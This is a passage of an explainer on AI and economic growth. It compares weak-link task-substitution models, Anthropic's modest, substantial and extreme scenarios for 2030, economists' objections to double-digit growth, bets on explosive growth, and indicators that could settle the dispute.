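The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose that an economy has two groups of tasks with equal weight, that half the workers do each, and that the elasticity is 0.5. If y₁ and y₂ are the output of each group, total output is:

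Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/y₁ + 0.5/y₂)

At first each group produces 1, so Y is 1. Then AI makes the first group of tasks free. That group's output grows without limit, 0.5/y₁ shrinks to zero, and Y becomes 2 × y₂. If the workers in the first group stay there, y₂ is still 1 and total output doubles. If they all move to the second group and work equally well there, y₂ rises to 2 and total output quadruples. Over 20 years, doubling works out to growth of 3.5 percent a year, and quadrupling to 7.2 percent.

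The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay put | Growth over 20 years | Output if all move | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 0% a year | 2.0 times | 3.5% a year |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.5% a year | 2.7 times | 5.1% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 3.5% a year | 4.0 times | 7.2% a year |
| 0.75 | 8.0 times | 11.0% a year | 16.0 times | 14.9% a year |

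Growth therefore depends heavily on how easily workers can change jobs and how fast automation happens. If AI took over half of all tasks in five years and every displaced worker changed jobs, quadrupling output would mean growth of 32 percent a year. That would count as explosive, but it would end after five years unless AI took over more tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that rapid automation could cause a surge in output that might be temporary. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent.

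Jones and Tonetti get much smaller gains, partly because they use an elasticity of 0.3 and don't reallocate workers. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, making everything that software does free and unlimited would raise output by only 2 percent. Pay for office and other cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, making all of that work free would raise output by 18 percent.

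They then simulate the future, allowing AI to speed up research as well as production. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and explodes around 2060, once machines can do every task. But the second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are hard to take literally.

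These simulations rely on uncertain historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

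Better evidence for weak links comes from earlier technologies that became cheap. Diane Coyle of the Bennett School of Public Policy cites an estimate that an hour of comfortable reading light took about three hours of work to buy in the mid-19th century, and less than half a second by the late 20th. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing is 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to fall in the same way, as spending shifts to things that stay scarce, such as trust and human relationships.

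This is a serious problem for the argument from labour's 60 percent share of income. That share reflects what human work costs today. If AI did half of the work almost for free, people would spend little on that half, and most income would go to whoever did the rest. AI would escape this limit only if it could also do the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

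### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, combine rapid automation with weak links, using an elasticity of 0.5. The table adds figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
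| US GDP growth | 2.4% a year | 5.4% a year | 15.4% a year |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Share of all work that uses AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | Little change | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. Anthropic thinks the extreme one would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Even so, the scenarios show that weak links don't rule out double-digit growth, which can happen with an elasticity of 0.5 if AI takes over cognitive work fast enough.

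The model probably understates the effect of AI on research. In all three scenarios, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work and the model leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation. It also leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

Other omissions make the growth figures too high. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model doesn't account for whether anyone can afford the extra output. If nearly one in eight workers had no job, consumer spending might well fall, and firms would have less reason to expand.

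### The case against double-digit growth soon

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and that a standard textbook model can turn this into explosive economic growth. In September 2026 Moll and Imas argued that it is nevertheless extremely unlikely to raise growth above 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years. For that to happen, they think all of the following would have to be true:

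- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and don't shift to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

If these five conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 17 percent chance that all five were true. They aren't independent, though, because AI that could do most research would probably be good at much other work too. The last condition may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's second model produces 30 percent growth with no new technology. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because it fails if even a modest amount of essential work still needs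 people.

Moll and Imas use growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a baseline, not a forecast. They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich by then requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on casual predictions because it shows that double-digit growth would be extraordinary, but it doesn't rule out such growth.

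Moll has also bet on the outcome. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, merely recovering from a recession would not count.

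At these odds, the fast-growth side profits on average only if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. So MacAskill could accept the bet while still thinking such growth was unlikely. Anthropic's extreme scenario would come close to the bet's growth threshold. Its GDP growth of 15.4 percent would be about 14.8 percent per person if the population grew by half a percent a year.

### Those who expect faster growth

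Moll and Imas quote several AI insiders who expect faster growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the decade ahead could bring annual growth of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

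Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects earlier automation. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel also argues that today's models learn poorly on the job, which makes them less productive than their other abilities suggest.

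Some of these forecasts are about AI's abilities and others are about output, and the dates for the two can be many years apart. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is after the bet ends and near the end of the period Moll and Imas discuss. Erdil could therefore agree with much of what they say about the next decade and still expect explosive growth later.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Their growth shows that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations quickly enough for double-digit growth. But those countries could copy existing technologies and sell to richer customers abroad, which a country already at the technological frontier can't do on the same scale.

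Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI’s impacts on economy, jobs* reports that hundreds of economists signed an open letter in July 2026, along with computer scientists and technology executives. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, but did not estimate growth or give a probability.

Economists and AI optimists still seldom persuade each other. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this is largely because economists take weak links more seriously. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may start from different beliefs. If so, new evidence will change their views only slowly.

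### What "AI alone" would mean

Few of these arguments are about AI software acting on an otherwise unchanged economy. Most also require other things to change:

| Argument | What AI would need |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research on existing chips | Little else at first |
| AI speeds up science in general | Laboratories, instruments and people to run experiments |
| AI takes over cognitive work | Data centres, electricity, reorganised firms and workers who change jobs |
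| AI replaces all labour | All of these, plus cheap robots and the materials to build them |

Software research is the only field in which AI alone could plausibly produce most of the progress, but better software would not by itself raise world output by 30 percent a year. People would still have to use the software to produce things they wanted, and by the weak-link argument, the tasks that still required humans would limit the gain.

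Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, which has no advanced robots, requires enormous investment. TFP rises by only 13.4 percent, while GDP rises by 32 percent. Since employment falls, extra capital has to supply most of the difference. A rough growth-accounting calculation suggests that the United States would need 40 to 50 percent more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI. Erdil and Besiroglu value the American capital stock at $70 trillion, so the extra capital would be worth about $30 trillion, three times what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to spend on data centres up to 2032.

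Firms would also have to change, as factories did for electric motors. According to EconoTimes, Imas and co-authors distinguish AI that is competent at single tasks from AI that can coordinate work within a firm.

AI might eventually design the robots, run the chip factories and manage the firms. Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, interviews Damon Binder, who has written a series on such an "industrial explosion". If one happened, there would be a strong case that AI triggered it. But even explosive growth would not be due to AI alone, in the sense that the extra output would also depend on the chips, energy and robots. As in the example of two technologies that need each other, an economist could credit much of the same growth to any of them.

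### Observations that would separate the views

Both sides expect new proofs and better software from AI, so these won't settle the dispute. Their predictions differ more clearly on incomes, prices and physical production.

| What to watch | If AI is replacing labour in general | If weak links limit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Falls far below 60% | Changes much less |
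| Spending on what AI produces | Becomes a large part of GDP and stays there | Falls as a share of GDP once AI gets cheap |
| Wages in jobs AI can't yet do | Rise, then fall behind output as robots take over | Keep rising with output |
| Labour used to make chips, power and data centres | Falls to a small part of their cost | Stays a large part of their cost |
| AI progress with a fixed number of chips | Speeds up | Slows as computing power and data run short |
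| Discoveries that need physical experiments | Speed up soon after mathematics | Lag far behind mathematics |

*Explosive growth from substitution* focuses on the labour used throughout AI's supply chain, from designing chips to generating electricity. If expanding AI requires many more workers, a shortage of them will still limit its growth. According to the post, no one has seriously tried to measure this labour, although doing so requires no guesses about future technology. Statisticians do measure workers' share of income, which has not fallen much in the 2020s.

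A fall in that share would be much more convincing if output per hour also accelerated and firms began to expand physical production without hiring. The fall would not be enough on its own, since profits can rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition.

The difference between full and nearly full automation could take decades to appear in growth data. Jones and Tonetti simulated one future in which machines eventually do every task and another in which people always do 3 percent of them. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth is almost the same in both for the next 75 years. Researchers could use early data to tell whether automation has sped up, but not whether it will ever be complete.

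Growth itself is the clearest test, but its results will arrive last. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager in which Matthew Barnett wins if world output or world energy use rises at least 30 percent above its previous yearly peak before 2043. Including energy is sensible because an economy that was rapidly building robots and data centres would probably use far more of it, even if what they produced was hard to value.
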